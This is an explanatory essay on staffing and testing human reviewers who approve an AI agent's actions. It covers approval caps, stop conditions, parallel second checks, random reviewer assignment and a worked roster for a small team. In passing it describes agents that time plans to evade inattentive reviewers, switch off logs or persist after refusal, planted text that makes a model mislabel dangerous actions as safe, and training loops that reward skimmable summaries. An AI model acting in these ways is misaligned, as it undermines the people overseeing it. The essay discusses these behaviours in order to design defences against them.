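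Reviewers may object less to planted errors if they help write them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which small groups of experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants wanted to contribute something meaningful and to exchange experience with other reviewers. Writing planted errors for colleagues would let reviewers do both, and would make the errors more varied.

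### A cap on approvals

The evidence doesn't support a single cap on how many items a person reviews for all kinds of work. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, while English mammogram readers kept up their catch rate through 200 cases. A team could start with a low cap and use planted tests to compare its catch rate early and late in a shift. If the two rates are about equal, it can raise the cap.

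The pace of approvals matters as well as their number. A cap of 50 a day wouldn't help much if all 50 arrived within 15 minutes. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to review 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. On its own, this pattern could mislead in either direction, since the English readers sped up without missing more cancers, while tired radiologists took longer over each X-ray. It is better treated as a reason to plant a few extra tests than as proof of carelessness.

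When a reviewer reaches the cap, the remaining requests have to wait or go to someone else. If the system approved them automatically, the cap would make things worse. A team can shorten the queue by letting harmless actions run without approval. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting an agent read data freely but requiring one reviewer's approval for minor changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

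AWS advises against letting a language model alone decide which actions are risky, because an attacker could plant text that causes the model to label a dangerous action as safe. Fixed rules should determine the risk instead. Each standing permission should cover a particular command or file rather than a whole type of action. The team can check a random sample of the actions that ran without approval, though the EDPS points out that those actions may already have caused harm.

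A cap also fails if managers reward speed. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the demands, but EDPS reports that many passed them without proper review, partly because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to remove such targets for reviewers and to bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

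### When to stop the AI, and who may disagree

Reviewers are often allowed to override a system but have good reason not to. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Even advisers who spotted mistakes were not free to correct them under these managers.

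Written conditions for stopping the AI protect reviewers who act on them. They should describe events that a tired newcomer could recognise, such as the agent trying to switch off a log, contacting someone outside the company, or repeating a request after a refusal. A team can stage these events with a test agent and record how often and how quickly each reviewer stops it. Reviewers will occasionally stop the AI needlessly, and managers have to accept this without complaint, or reviewers will soon hesitate to stop it at all.

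Standard rules could also suppress the rare reviewer who is right when the procedure is wrong. Stanislav Petrov's protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts, and he was right not to. Rules can leave room for such a reviewer if they restrict only the decision to keep the agent running. Everyone must stop the agent when a written condition applies, unless a colleague agrees to let it continue, and anyone may stop it for any other reason, including a bad feeling they can't explain.

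This works only where stopping is fairly harmless. For Petrov, holding back a true alarm could have been as disastrous as passing on a false one. Bail judges can also make serious errors in both directions. Forbidding them to override the algorithm would have improved results on average, but worsened those of the few judges who did better than the algorithm. In such work, an organisation could let reviewers depart from the standard procedure if their measured results justify it. Identifying those reviewers takes a lot of data, because little besides their results distinguished the better judges.

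### Handovers, second checks and assignment

At each handover, the next reviewer should repeat back the main points, as in the I-PASS programme for hospital doctors, and say explicitly that they are now in charge. A team can measure how well this works by adding a harmless open item, such as a file that still needs checking, to some handover notes and seeing whether the next reviewer opens the file. A 15-minute overlap three times a day adds about five paid hours a week.

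Irreversible actions justify adding a second person, provided the two don't influence each other. EDPS distinguishes between a sequential check, in which a colleague reviews the first person's decision, and a parallel one, in which each decides without knowing the other's view. A software team should use the parallel form. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers can record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This should also make it harder for one persuasive AI explanation to mislead both reviewers.

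Random assignment lets the organisation compare reviewers fairly and improves security. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to avoid detection. An agent can't pick a lenient reviewer if a computer draws the name after the agent has submitted its request. The draw should include only people who know the subject, so that a web designer isn't assigned to review a database change.

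The log should record who checked what, when the request arrived, when the reviewer answered and what they decided. The AI Act will require six months of logs, but these cover only what the system itself records. Six months is also too short to compare good reviewers with each other, which can take more than a year of tests.

Organisations should be careful about using these logs to train an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training on those approvals teaches the agent to produce more of them. This can happen without anyone intending it. Training only on approvals that a second person has confirmed could avoid some of the problem.

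### When no qualified reviewer is free

At some point, a reviewer will be ill, asleep or already at the cap. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer after a set time and, if nobody responds, normally blocking the action. A team can test this by deliberately leaving some requests unanswered.

Blocking isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave it unusable, and a hospital can't leave an urgent scan unread until Monday. The organisation has to decide in advance what a safe state is for each task. It might, for instance, require the agent to finish or undo the current step before pausing. It also can't rely on the AI to refer decisions to a person at the right moment. EDPS notes that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to hand the decision over.

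### A small team that covers an agent day and night

Suppose five engineers oversee an agent that maintains an online shop around the clock. The agent makes two requests for approval every hour, or 48 a day. Six of the 48 are for irreversible actions, such as deleting customer records.

Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times, with three short overlaps a day, would take about 173 hours a week, or 35 from each engineer. That would leave little time for other work and no slack for illness. The team instead runs two seven-hour shifts between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. with one 15-minute overlap, which takes about 100 hours a week. Overnight, the agent may read files and prepare changes in an isolated copy of the shop, but it can't touch the live site.

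Before the roster starts, each engineer practises stopping the agent and checks a batch of work with ten planted errors. Four of the five engineers catch eight or nine errors. The fifth catches four and comes off the roster for training, so the others work 25 hours a week as reviewers until the fifth passes a new test.

At 8 a.m., 20 requests are waiting from the night. Another 14 arrive during the morning shift and 14 during the evening shift. Six of these 48 requests are irreversible and need two reviewers each, which makes 54 checks a day. The team adds two planted tests, for a total of 56. Each shift is capped at 30 checks, so the morning reviewer does 30, which takes five hours at ten minutes each, and the evening reviewer does the other 26. Irreversible requests wait until reviewers on two different shifts have checked them, and neither reviewer sees the other's verdict before deciding.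 Only one reviewer is on duty at a time, so the computer can't draw names within a shift and instead randomly assigns people to mornings and evenings.

One engineer is on call at night. If an alarm goes off at 3 a.m., the engineer is allowed to stop the agent or restore the last working version of the shop, but not to approve anything new. With practice, someone who has just woken up can probably do either of these reliably, but judging an unfamiliar change would be much harder.

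To estimate the benefit, suppose one request in 500 is dangerous, or about 35 a year. If the four remaining reviewers catch 85% of these and the fifth would have caught 40%, the original roster would have caught 76% on average and missed about eight a year, while the new arrangement would miss about five. For irreversible actions, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between two reviewers' misses, the misses would fall from about one a year to one every three years.

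Five misses a year is still a lot for a payment system, so the team also needs an automated check and a quick way to undo ordinary changes. The two planted tests a day give each reviewer ten results in about three weeks, which is enough to spot another very weak reviewer. It would take four months to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90% of planted tests from one who catches 70%.

If one of the four falls ill, the other three can cover the shifts at 33 hours each. If two are away, the agent stays in its overnight mode during any shift that nobody qualified can take. The team knows this mode works because the agent runs in it every night. This arrangement delays some changes by a day or more, and a competitor whose agent works unsupervised at night may move faster.

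Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, small businesses that can't afford a compliance department may be especially unsure whether their oversight meets the law. The agent's provider could help such a business by supplying planted errors, a test agent and software that keeps the results. The business's engineers would still have to take the tests, because the provider can't know which of them will be on duty.
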